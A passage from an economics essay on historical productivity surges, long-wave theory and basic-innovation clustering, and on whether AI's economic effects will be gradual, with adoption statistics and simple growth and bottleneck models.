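| Old capital stayed in use longer | 1.68 | 3rd |
| Small correction for idle capacity | 2.03 | 2nd |
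| Price weights updated yearly | 2.09 | 2nd |
| Small correction and yearly weights | 2.26 | 1st |
| Field's full correction for idle capacity | 2.29 | 1st |

Gordon's ranking of periods by productivity growth has changed too. His adjustments in 2000 cut estimated growth in 1928–1950 from 1.90% to 1.05% a year and put 1950–1964 slightly ahead. His later paper, *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, again ranks 1928–1950 as the fastest period by far. A review of his 2016 book in The New York Review of Books describes an alternative series in which growth rises more smoothly and the Depression and war years do not stand out.

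These estimates therefore don't firmly establish which decade was the most progressive. They give much stronger evidence for the broader pattern, since all of them show faster growth in the middle of the century than before or after it.

### How much came from the great inventions?

Gordon never calculated how much the great inventions contributed to productivity growth, so Bakker and colleagues tried to. They assigned industries to four of Gordon's groups of inventions: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and oil, and communication and entertainment. These industries accounted for about 23% of output and 38% of total factor productivity (TFP) growth in 1899–1941. Their share of TFP growth rose from 29% in the first decade to 45% in 1929–1941, or 56% with estimated spillovers to other manufacturers. Bakker and colleagues conclude that the great inventions were important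 but not dominant.

That conclusion depends on how two large industries are classified. Wholesale and retail trade counts as part of the internal combustion group, because cars and trucks made supermarkets possible. It supplied 27 of the 45 percentage points in the 1930s, though some of its gains probably had other causes. Farming, which supplied another 11% of TFP growth, counts as outside the great inventions, although farmers were using tractors, electricity and artificial fertiliser. Leaving out trade reduces the share for the 1930s to 18%, while including trade, farming and spillovers raises it to about two-thirds. The test also stops in 1941, less than halfway through Gordon's fifty years.

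Gordon has more difficulty explaining why British and German firms fell further behind, since they could use the same inventions and many did. Output per hour in German manufacturing fell from 60% of the American level in 1909 to 45% in 1936. Slightly over half of the gap in 1936 came from less efficient production, not from differences in equipment. Bakker and colleagues credit the American lead to a well-educated workforce, heavy spending on research and strong competition, which drove out weak firms. The inventions may have been necessary for the surge but were not enough to produce it.

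### How slow changes can add up to a surge

The American productivity surge was partly a series of smaller surges, with different industries leading at different times. Manufacturing supplied about three-quarters of American TFP growth in the 1920s, but its own TFP growth then halved, from 4.7% a year in 1919–1929 to 2.3% in 1929–1941. Between the same periods, TFP growth rose from 0.9% to 3.4% a year in wholesale and retail trade, and from 1.1% to 2.5% in farming.

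A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose three technologies each add 30 percentage points of productivity growth in total, spread over many years along an S-curve:

share of the gain achieved by year t = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.11(t − m)))

The year when half of a technology's gain has arrived is m, which is 1930 for technology A, 1945 for B and 1960 for C. Each technology takes about forty years to go from 10% to 90% of its gain, and none ever adds more than 0.83 points a year.

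| Points of growth a year | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1920 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 1920–1940 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| 1940–1960 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1.63 |
| 1960–1980 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Total growth more than triples between the first two periods and drops below 0.2 points a year after 1980, although no technology spread quickly. Timing matters as much as the size of the gains. If the midpoints were 1900, 1945 and 1990, the same three technologies would together never add more than about 0.9 points a year. Gordon's view that clustering made the growth exceptional is therefore compatible with the gradualist view that each part of it was slow.

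The actual changes were more abrupt than in this example. American TFP growth rose by one percentage point between 1909–1919 and 1919–1929, about twice the rise in the example, though the First World War may have held down the earlier figure. The example fits the end of the surge even less well, since TFP growth fell by 1.7 points between 1960–1973 and 1973–1989, compared with about 0.7 in the example. Inventions that spread slowly should also stop adding to growth slowly, so something else probably helped to end the surge.

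Gordon's explanation is that inventions after 1970 mostly affected entertainment, communication and information, and did much less for food, clothing, housing and transport. Crawford (2020), who writes about the history of progress, compares Gordon's book to a murder mystery in which nobody investigates the murder.

### Could it happen only once?

Some of the gains can't recur. A country can bring running water and electric light to its homes only once, and infant mortality can't fall by another twenty percentage points. But a later group of inventions might still raise productivity as much in other ways, and one example is too few to show how often such groups appear.

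Gordon's forecast of productivity growth depends partly on his assumption that the fast growth of 1994–2004 is unlikely to recur. Output per hour grew by 2.26% a year in that decade, when offices replaced paper with computers and the internet. He leaves it out and averages the rest of 1970–2015, which gives 1.38%. He then subtracts 0.18 points for slower progress in education and forecasts 1.20% a year for 2015–2040. Including the fast decade would raise the forecast to about 1.4%. His forecast for the disposable income of a typical American is only 0.3% a year, but it also allows for ageing, inequality and public debt, so it isn't mainly a forecast about invention.

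AI may provide a test. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small, and that a recent pickup in productivity growth probably has earlier causes. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, but suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. At that rate, output per hour would rise faster than it did in 1920–1970, unless hours worked also grew by more than 1% a year.

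Mokyr replies to Gordon that science and technology improve each other. Better instruments lead to discoveries, which lead to better techniques and instruments, as happened with the telescope and the microscope and is happening again with computers. Even if the easiest inventions have already been made, advances in science keep making harder ones possible. This is a good reason to expect invention to continue, but a weaker reason to expect another productivity surge, which would also require the new inventions to reach large parts of the economy at about the same time.

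## Do basic innovations come in long waves?

Gordon describes a single wave of exceptional American growth, but other economists think that such waves recur about every fifty years. In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev found long swings in prices and interest rates in England, France and the United States, and thought he saw them in trade and in coal and iron production too. According to Korotayev and Tsirel's *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (2010), he dated the upswings from about 1790 to the 1810s, from about 1850 to the early 1870s, and from the 1890s to the First World War. He also noticed that many important inventions appeared during downswings but came into wide use only in the next upswing.

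Later researchers mostly agree on the dates. In *The Long Wave Debate 3*, the political scientist Joshua Goldstein compared 33 scholars' dates and found only small differences. But many of the scholars had used prices, the easiest records to find, so they agreed partly because they had used the same evidence. Goldstein thinks the main question is whether production also moved in waves.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter proposed a cause for the waves in *Business Cycles* (1939). He thought that only a few people can introduce a radical innovation, but that a swarm of imitators follows once they succeed. Their investment brings prosperity until it disturbs prices and costs so much that firms can no longer plan. Innovation then slows while the economy adjusts. Simon Kuznets drew up this table of the waves in *Schumpeter's Business Cycles* (1940), and Schumpeter checked it.

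| Leading technologies | Prosperity | Recession | Depression | Revival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, iron, steam power | 1787–1800 | 1801–1813 | 1814–1827 | 1828–1842 |
| Railways | 1843–1857 | 1858–1869 | 1870–1885 | 1886–1897 |
| Electricity, cars | 1898–1911 | 1912–1925 | 1926–1939 | |

Only the railways fit the growth accounts well. Steam added almost nothing to British growth until well after the first prosperity, and American factories made their great gains from electricity in the 1920s, when the third wave was supposedly in recession and then depression. Schumpeter could reply that he expected output to be higher in the recession than in the prosperity before it. This reply reduces the conflict but makes the theory harder to test, because fast growth could then fit either phase.

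### Kuznets's objections

Kuznets, who was generally sympathetic to the book, could not see why innovations should bunch together. If imitators take over as soon as an innovation succeeds, the gifted entrepreneur is free to start something new in another industry, so innovations should arrive in a steady stream. Schumpeter's explanation works only if great entrepreneurs are so rare that some periods have none, and Kuznets doubted that Schumpeter believed they were that rare.

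Kuznets found it plausible that inventions themselves come in bunches, but only the very largest, such as steam power and electricity. Even their timing might depend on the economy. Engineers may have turned seriously to electricity only when they had exhausted the possibilities of steam.

Kuznets also objected that nobody had shown a fifty-year cycle in production or employment. Kondratiev had relied largely on prices and interest rates, which peaked around the Napoleonic Wars, the years after the American Civil War, and the First World War. Schumpeter mostly judged production by looking at charts. He thought iron consumption in Britain, Germany and the United States showed his cycles "very well". Kuznets looked at the same charts and saw no long wave in Britain or Germany, and two shorter waves in the United States.

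### Do depressions push firms to innovate?

In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch proposed an answer to Kuznets's first objection. He studied basic innovations, the first commercial uses of something fundamentally new. A basic innovation differs from Mokyr's macroinvention, which is the idea itself and may take decades to reach the market.

In Mensch's account, firms neglect radical ideas in good times because they can earn enough by improving what they already sell. Eventually their markets fill up and the improvements become trivial. Profits fall, and in the depression that follows, firms become desperate enough to try radical ideas. Several basic innovations then reach the market together and start the next long period of growth. Mensch dated the most recent clusters to the 1880s and the 1930s. He also found that inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations, as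 his theory requires.

Field's evidence that the 1930s were highly progressive seems to support Mensch, but Field credits the Depression with only some of that progress.

In 1981, John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete criticised Mensch's data because many of his cases came from a book about the sources of invention that was never meant to be a representative sample. They found weaker clustering, mostly early in the upswing, and argued that when an innovation spreads matters more than when it first appears. *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) describes Clark, Freeman and Soete's view that a group of innovations may take many years to break through, and that firms keep improving the innovations as they adopt them. This version of long-wave theory is close to gradualism, and it doesn't require depressions to cause innovation.

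Carlota Perez, who worked with Freeman, divides each technological revolution into two periods of roughly twenty to thirty years each. During *installation*, investors put large sums into new industries and infrastructure, often creating a financial bubble that ends in a crash. During *deployment*, governments and firms change their rules, training and management to suit the technology, and its benefits spread across the economy. Perez's theory extends the idea of complementary investment from the factory to the whole society. However, its periods are flexible enough to fit many histories in hindsight.

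Freeman later wrote a history of long waves with Francisco Louçã. Louçã explains on BBVA OpenMind that they cared more about changes in the structure of the economy than about growth statistics, because such totals "conceal as much as they reveal". This is reasonable, since a new industry can transform a region without much effect on national output. But Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, replies that Kondratiev and Schumpeter both expected the waves to appear in the data, and that dropping this expectation turns a testable theory into a way of dividing history into periods.

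### What counts as a basic innovation?

Researchers need a list of basic innovations to test whether they cluster, and have mostly relied on expert opinion to make one. Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, combined three lists, by Mensch, by Jaap van Duijn, and by Heinz-Dieter Haustein and Erich Neuwirth. The lists have 133, 158 and 170 entries and cover 311 different innovations, so the average innovation appears on only about half of the lists.

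Kleinknecht counted an innovation once for each list it appeared on, to give more weight to innovations the experts agreed on. But the other compilers knew Mensch's list, so some of that agreement may reflect his influence. Van Duijn compiled his list independently of Haustein and Neuwirth, and their two lists overlap only modestly. Kleinknecht still found a similar pattern after leaving out Mensch's list.

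Innovations are also hard to date consistently. One list may date the steamship from its first commercial success and another from its first Atlantic crossing. Air conditioning could be dated to its first use in cinemas in 1922 or to its arrival in the mass market thirty years later. Kleinknecht expected few innovations in 1901–1927 and many in 1927–1962, so the choice of date decides whether air conditioning counts for or against the theory.

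Kleinknecht took those periods from an earlier study of economic growth and moved them twelve years earlier, because he assumed that innovation comes before growth. He then tested whether the average number of innovations differed between neighbouring periods. These are the results for Haustein and Neuwirth's list.

| Period | Expected rate | Basic innovations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | Low | 0.86 |
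| 1881–1901 | High | 1.76 |
| 1901–1927 | Low | 0.81 |
| 1927–1962 | High | 1.44 |
| 1962–1972 | Low | 1.27 |

All the changes are in the expected direction, and all but the last are statistically significant. The combined list gave a similar pattern, and moving the periods by ten or fifteen years made little difference. But Kleinknecht found no good evidence of waves before the middle of the nineteenth century, which removes Schumpeter's first wave and leaves only two.

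Solomos Solomou had reached the opposite conclusion in 1986, finding that the lists were consistent with random variation. Kleinknecht points out that Solomou tested van Duijn's list using the dates of Mensch's narrow clusters, although van Duijn's innovations rise and fall in broader waves. Kleinknecht and Solomou used some of the same data and disagreed largely because they divided the years differently.

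Kleinknecht also tested a separate collection of breakthrough patents for 363 important items, such as the addressograph and the zip fastener. Patents for new products showed the expected waves, though less strongly, but those for new processes showed a different pattern. The theory gives no obvious reason to exclude process patents.

### Random bunches and regular cycles

Silverberg objects that Kleinknecht and Solomou both used tests designed for normally distributed data, but small yearly counts of innovations are not normally distributed. The choice of periods is also a problem, because any random series has stretches above and below its average, and a researcher who draws the period boundaries around those stretches will find a difference between periods.

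A better test, which Nuvolari and colleagues also used on English patents, compares the variance of the yearly counts with their mean. In a Poisson process the two are equal. The test must allow for the long-term rise in innovation, because a rising rate increases the variance even without clusters. Extra variance after this adjustment is evidence of clustering, but not necessarily of a cycle.

Suppose that the expected number of innovations is one in a poor year and three in a good year, and that half of all years are good. The average is two a year, and the variance is three instead of two. If blocks of 25 good years alternate with blocks of 25 poor years, there is a fifty-year wave. If a coin toss decides whether each year is good or poor, there is no wave. The variance is three in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether a good year makes the next year more likely to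 be good, and whether the pattern repeats.

Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the Waves*, tested for clustering with a new list that combined van Duijn's with Haustein and Neuwirth's, counting each innovation once and using the earliest date given. They found more variance than a Poisson process with a rising trend would produce, so basic innovations seem to cluster, unlike the English macroinventions. But they found no regular cycle, and no sign that one burst of innovation leads to another. They conclude that long-wave theorists "have stretched the statistical evidence too far".

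De Groot and Franses used the same list and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They tried 66 possible lengths and kept the five that fitted best, but two of these (13 and 34 years) were not statistically significant in the final model. The 61-year cycle has a p-value of 0.0001, so it would remain significant after a correction for trying so many lengths. But their model assumes no clustering apart from the cycles, and a simpler trend than the one Silverberg and Verspagen needed. Both assumptions can make a long cycle look more certain than it is.

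Their cycles also have an inconsistent relationship with the economy. Low points in Kondratiev's wave coincided with low points in innovation between 1750 and 1850, but with high points in innovation from 1883 to 1970. Mensch's theory predicts only the later pattern.

Long swings in growth may occur without clusters of innovation. Silverberg describes a computer model that he built with Doris Lehnert, in which innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate. Each one spreads slowly as firms invest in new equipment and scrap the old. The simulated economy has strong but irregular swings of about 40 to 60 years. A long swing in output is therefore weak evidence for a burst of innovation just before it, although the model doesn't prove that real economies work this way.

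### Looking for the wave in world output

Economists have also looked for long waves directly in output, using spectral analysis. This method breaks a series into regular waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each accounts for. Korotayev and Tsirel applied it to the growth of world GDP from 1871 to 2007 and found a wave of 52 or 53 years. In the original figures, this wave accounted for only about 5% of the variation and was not statistically significant.

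They then replaced the growth rates for 1914–1946 with a constant to remove the effects of the world wars and the Depression. The result still fell just short of the usual 5% significance threshold, and passed it only when they combined the wave with another of about 17 years, which they interpreted as part of the same cycle. The adjustment is understandable, because wars can hide a slower pattern, but it replaces almost a quarter of the data, including a downswing that the theory is supposed to explain.

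Korotayev and Tsirel also compare average growth in successive phases.

| Phase | Years | World GDP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Downswing | 1876–1894 | 1.68 |
| Upswing | 1895–1913 | 2.57 |
| Downswing | 1914–1946 | 1.50 |
| Upswing | 1947–1973 | 4.84 |
| Downswing | 1974–1991 | 3.05 |
| Upswing | 1992–2007 | 3.49 |

The alternation is less convincing than it looks, because six different numbers in random order would alternate in the predicted direction about one time in twelve. The chance is higher if a researcher can adjust the dates. The largest contrast, between 1914–1946 and 1947–1973, could also reflect a single episode in which two wars and a depression held growth back and the economy then recovered.

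The main difficulty is the shortage of data. These figures cover fewer than three full cycles, and even two centuries would contain only four. Researchers also have to remove the long-term trend before they can look for a cycle, and Silverberg warns that a flexible enough trend can produce almost any long cycle one wants. Rainer Metz, who reported long waves in European and world output in 1992, later withdrew the finding. Several other researchers found no long waves in national figures.

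### Long waves in forecasts about AI

The theory still appears in forecasts. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, uses it to explain why growth in output per hour fell from 2.3% a year in 1947–2007 to 1.6% afterwards. On this view, computers and the internet have delivered most of their gains, and AI and robotics are not yet ready to replace them. ITIF expects a major technology to bring 20 to 30 years of strong growth once it is cheap and good enough, and hopes that AI will restore something close to the old rate.

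Long-wave theory has not helped much in forecasting such turning points. In 2010 Korotayev and Tsirel could not say whether the financial crisis was the start of a long downswing or a pause before faster growth that would peak in 2018–2020.

In *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* (2020), Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina find that developing countries now generate the long wave in world growth, whereas rich countries did before. Developing countries can grow quickly by adopting technologies that already exist elsewhere, so an upswing in their growth need not follow a new cluster of basic innovations.

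The evidence supports a weaker claim, that major innovations arrive unevenly and can take decades to affect growth. This is a reason to take ITIF's caution about AI seriously, but it is no basis for predicting when an AI boom might start or for expecting one to last 20 or 30 years.

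## Does this history imply that AI's effects will be gradual?

Long waves are a poor guide to the timing of an AI boom, but some economists and computer scientists draw a simpler lesson from steam and electricity, which is that AI's effects will be gradual. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI is a general purpose technology.
2. Such technologies raise productivity substantially only after complementary investment, such as training, new procedures and new equipment.
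3. That investment takes decades.

If all three are true, AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve.

*Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) supports only a weaker version of the claim that AI's effects will be gradual. Steam, electricity and information technology all raised productivity after a lag, but Crafts considers the lag substantial only for steam and electricity. According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), Crafts expected AI to bring benefits sooner than steam or electricity did, because rich countries now spend more on research and have better capital markets.

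The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and people's use of those products. Companies learn where a product fails by seeing it used, and then have to improve it and try again. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of testing had to be safe, whereas AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so each organisation may have to learn separately how to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that economic effects would be gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

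In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they add that people can change the institutions that cause delays. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether computer simulation and different rules could shorten the trials. If so, new technologies need not face the same delays as past ones.

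As with electricity, the length of computing's delay depends on the starting date. Baily, Byrne and colleagues write in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026) that computing's productivity surge came about fifty years after the advances of the 1940s, including the transistor. The delay is much shorter if counted from the personal computer. For AI, a forty-year delay would have ended in 1996 if counted from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, an early meeting of AI researchers, but would end in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT.

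### How fast is AI spreading?

People adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted personal computers or the internet. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18–64 had used generative AI, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2026) finds that generative AI also spread faster at work than the personal computer had.

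Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was expensive and a chatbot is cheap to try, so any comparison of the two should count hours of use. The objection is good because only 10% of American workers used generative AI every workday in late 2024. Chatbots also spread quickly because people already had the phones and computers to run them on, which is one reason to expect a shorter delay than electricity had.

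Recent figures for adoption range from a quarter to over two-thirds, depending on who is counted.

| Who was counted | Date | Share using or paying for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | average of six surveys to early October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US businesses in one company's payment records | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | published in early 2026 | 69% |
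| US individuals (generative AI only) | May 2026 | 62% |

The two lowest figures come from a Census Bureau survey that counts a small shop and a large bank as one firm each. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports the figure for all firms, and Willison (2026) calculated the one for large firms in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The 55.9% figure covers only businesses in the records of the payments company Ramp, which may not be typical, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nevertheless describes it as more than half of all businesses.

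The Census figures are the best guide to the trend, although the bureau changed its question in November 2025. The share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The new question asks about use in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under a year. Between December and May, 20–23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), so adoption has at least kept up with firms' plans.

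Most users still don't use AI very much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 57% of American firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that only a quarter of people who use generative AI do so every day. If that share applies to the 62% in the table, about 15% of Americans use it daily.

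Spending on AI is growing much faster than the number of users. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is about 0.2% of American GDP at an annual rate, though some of the customers are abroad. Quarterly growth had slowed to 47%. If it stayed there for another year, revenue would reach about 1% of GDP, the same as railway output's average share of British GDP in 1830–1850. A share this small adds little to national growth, but AI could pass through this stage in a few years instead of decades.

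### Has productivity risen yet?

American productivity has grown faster since ChatGPT's release, but it is unclear how much AI has contributed. Syverson, in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, reports that output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. If the faster growth lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7% higher than otherwise. Past booms driven by general purpose technologies raised growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two. Even if AI caused the whole 0.7-point increase, its effect so far would be smaller than theirs.

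AI probably did not start the acceleration, which began when investment in AI was still small and many new businesses were opening after the pandemic. Syverson also found that sectors that had adopted more AI by 2025 tended to contribute more to the acceleration, but the relationship is weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception because it adopted little AI but had a large gain. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson warns against dropping a sector just because it doesn't fit.

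For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. Steam's contribution to British growth peaked at about the same rate, eighty years or more after Watt's patent. If the executives are right, AI's effect will be modest compared with recent forecasts, but it will come much earlier in the technology's life than steam's did.

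The figures so far are consistent with both a gradual path and the early years of an abrupt one. Official statistics may also miss investment in reorganisation, so slow measured growth would be weak evidence against a later surge.

### Why AI might not follow the pattern

Unlike steam engines or electric motors, AI can do some of the work of improving the technology itself and of reorganizing firms to use it. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a major problem in mathematics that had been open since 1991. AI systems can also draft new procedures, write the software that connects a firm's departments, and train its staff. These are the complementary investments that took so long with earlier technologies.

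Two of the other causes of delay are also weaker for AI. Steam power stayed expensive for decades, whereas the cost of computing has fallen quickly. Baily and colleagues compare two graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. The processors' prices imply that a given amount of computing cost 98% less in 2024 than in 2007. Unlike a steam-driven factory, an office usually has little equipment to scrap before it can use AI.

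Economists use the term "invention of a method of invention" for a technology that makes research more productive. An earlier version of the same study, *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), illustrates the idea with three inventions. The light bulb gave productivity a one-time boost, which was complete once every workplace had one. The dynamo led to a series of further inventions, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The microscope made research more productive, which can raise growth for longer still. Baily and colleagues think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

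This makes a lasting effect more likely, but it doesn't guarantee a fast one. Crafts describes the essence of the First Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention", yet British productivity grew by less than 1% a year for decades. The microscope and the new methods of the eighteenth century helped human researchers, whose numbers grew slowly. The case for abrupt change depends on AI replacing researchers, because companies can run more copies of a model as soon as they have the computers.

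In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) accepts that general purpose technologies usually have gradual effects, but argues that AI would belong with the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions if it replaced human labour in most fields. This comparison is better evidence that the change would be very large than that it would be sudden, since farming took thousands of years to spread and the Industrial Revolution was also gradual.

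### When would AI research speed itself up?

Whether AI could cause a rapid acceleration in its own development depends on two things: how much better AI speeds up research, and how much harder each further improvement is to find. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that doubling their ability doubles its speed, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires d times as much research as the one before, then

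time for the nth doubling = 12 × (d / 2)ⁿ⁻¹ months

If d is 1.5, the second doubling takes 9 months and the third less than 7. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take under four years. If d is 2.5, the second doubling takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work. In this example, progress speeds up only if d is below 2.

The dividing line moves if research also needs something that AI can't easily multiply, such as computing power for experiments. Suppose doubling AI's ability speeds up research only 1.4 times, because the systems spend much of their time waiting for results. Progress then accelerates only if d is below 1.4, so the fast case, with a d of 1.5, becomes a slow one. A small change in either number can make the difference between an explosion and a slowdown, and nobody has measured either well.

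The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the fast case to be close. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts moved a lot in one update, so they could easily move again.

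Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they have found evidence that this isn't close. When they had leading AI agents write research papers on open-ended questions, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They think the gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks whose results are easy to check is growing. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so the recent theorems don't show whether AI can choose a good research question. But much of AI research consists of changing a program and seeing whether its score improves, which is easy to check. The disagreement is largely about how much of the remaining work requires human judgement.

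Growth in the whole economy could also become explosive if AI and robots were able to do all the work, including making more robots. In the usual model, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are only so many people to work with them. Full automation would remove that limit. Suppose every $100 of such machines produced $30 of goods a year, their owners reinvested half of this, and $5 of the machines wore out each year. The stock of machines, and the economy with it, would grow by 10% a year. If better designs doubled production to $60, growth would rise to 25%. No economy is close to this, because the machines would have to replace miners, builders and electricians as well as programmers.

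### How much do bottlenecks slow growth?

Most work combines tasks that all have to be done. If AI can do only some of them, the others become bottlenecks, and economists call this a weak-link problem. Suppose that a project takes 100 hours and AI can do 80 hours' worth of the tasks a thousand times faster. The project now takes just over 20 hours, so productivity rises fivefold. Making AI a million times faster would hardly help, because people still need 20 hours for the rest. In general,

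gain in productivity = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

where s is the share of the original time that AI can take over and k is how many times faster it does that part.

| Share of work AI can do | Gain if AI is 10 times faster | Gain if AI is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5.0 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |

These figures explain how an AI system can be superhuman at many tasks and still add little to output. They limit the total gain but not how fast it arrives, so they don't show that growth must be slow. At the rate American output per hour grew from 1920 to 1970, a fivefold gain would take almost 60 years. If AI took over 80% of all work within 20 years, the same gain would mean growth of over 8% a year.

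Bottlenecks could even make growth more abrupt near the end of automation. If AI's share of the work rises from 50% to 80%, the possible gain rises from 2 times to 5 times, and at 95% it reaches 20 times. An economy could therefore change little for years and then change quickly as AI took over the last difficult tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will move to tasks that AI can't yet do, including new ones, so the share left to humans may never become very small. This happened with earlier machines, but it may not happen again if AI learns new tasks as quickly as people invent them.

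Physical capital is another limit. Suppose that AI suddenly gave the economy ten times as much labour but no new buildings, machines or power stations. In the standard growth accounting formula, with capital earning a third of income, output would be about 4.6 times as high, rather than ten. Even this is probably too high for the short run, because a steel mill can't make much more steel just by adding engineers. Building takes time, and Baily and colleagues warn that a wrong forecast of demand could leave investors with too many data centres. But AI could help to design and manage construction, and rising profits would encourage more building. A shortage of capital seems likely to delay a boom by years, but not by the forty years that American factories took to gain from electricity.

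Regulation and organisation are harder to estimate because they depend on what people decide. A hospital can't use an AI doctor until the law allows it, and managers may not want to reorganise their own departments. Competition weakens these obstacles where new firms can enter. Electric utilities found their best customers among firms building new plants, and AI may likewise advance mainly through companies that build their operations around it. If such companies took 3% of older firms' remaining market each year, they would win half the market in about 23 years. At 10% a year, it would take them less than 7. They would need a large advantage to grow at the faster rate, and in medicine or law, regulators could keep them out altogether.

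The historical argument for gradual effects is stronger for the next few years than for the next few decades. Organisations are still changing slowly, and most managers expect modest gains. But history gives much less guidance about an economy in which AI can do nearly all research and most other work, because no earlier technology came close to doing that.

### Capability without wide adoption

AI research could change quickly while the rest of the economy changes slowly. If a few AI companies replaced all their researchers with AI, Census Bureau statistics would hardly change, because those companies are a tiny share of American firms. The slow spread of AI through shops and hospitals is therefore weak evidence about the pace of research inside those companies. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* draws a related distinction between AI that developers can test entirely in a laboratory, which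 develops quickly, and AI that needs a real-world trial for each version, which develops slowly. Much AI research can be tested in a laboratory, although large experiments still take time and computing power.

Some dangers don't require wide adoption either. One person with a capable enough model could attack a power grid or try to make a dangerous virus, even if most firms had never used AI. A system could also cause harm during testing, before its developer had sold it to anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of research has little direct effect on them. This is reasonable for risks such as widespread job losses, which can't happen until many employers use AI, but not for an attack that needs only one user.

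Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want societies to become more resilient, so that fewer attacks succeed and those that do cause less damage. But resilience also needs complementary investment. Hospitals and utilities have to replace vulnerable software, and governments have to prepare for outbreaks. If organisations change as slowly as they did with electricity, they may also be late to build their defences.
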